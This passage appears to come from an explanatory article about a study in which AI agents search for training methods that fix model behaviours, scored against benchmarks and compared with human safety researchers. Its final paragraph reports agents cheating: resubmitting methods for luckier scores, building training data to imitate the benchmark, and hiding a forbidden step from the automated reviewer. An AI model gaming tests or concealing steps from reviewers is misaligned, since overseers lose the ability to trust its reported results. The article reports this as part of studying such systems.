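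The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, the evaluator calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the new method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would therefore score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. This meant agents couldn't succeed by fixing only the easy cases. The evaluator also disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at general tasks.

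For all ten behaviours, the best-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the behaviours, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to reach that result.

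The comparison favours the agents in two ways. They could improve a method after seeing its score, while each human researcher submitted an idea without seeing any results. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it is probably partly due to luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error in their scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct contest.

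But a company would use the agents this way, because many attempts cost little. Model use costs about $4 an hour per agent, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the cost of chips for training. A human researcher at the study's rate of $150 an hour costs $1,200 for eight hours.

The agents didn't seem to need human guidance on where to start, either. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let another 30 choose their own direction, and the human ideas didn't improve performance. When every idea gets a score within an hour or so, a poor first choice does little harm. The agents in the other experiment had no such score, and their early choices shaped the rest of the project.

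Even here, people had to guard against cheating by the agents. Chen and colleagues found it in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those results. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. When the agents worked to improve only one benchmark, the resulting method didn't carry over to others, so people also had to know which set of benchmarks would capture the behaviour they wanted to fix.
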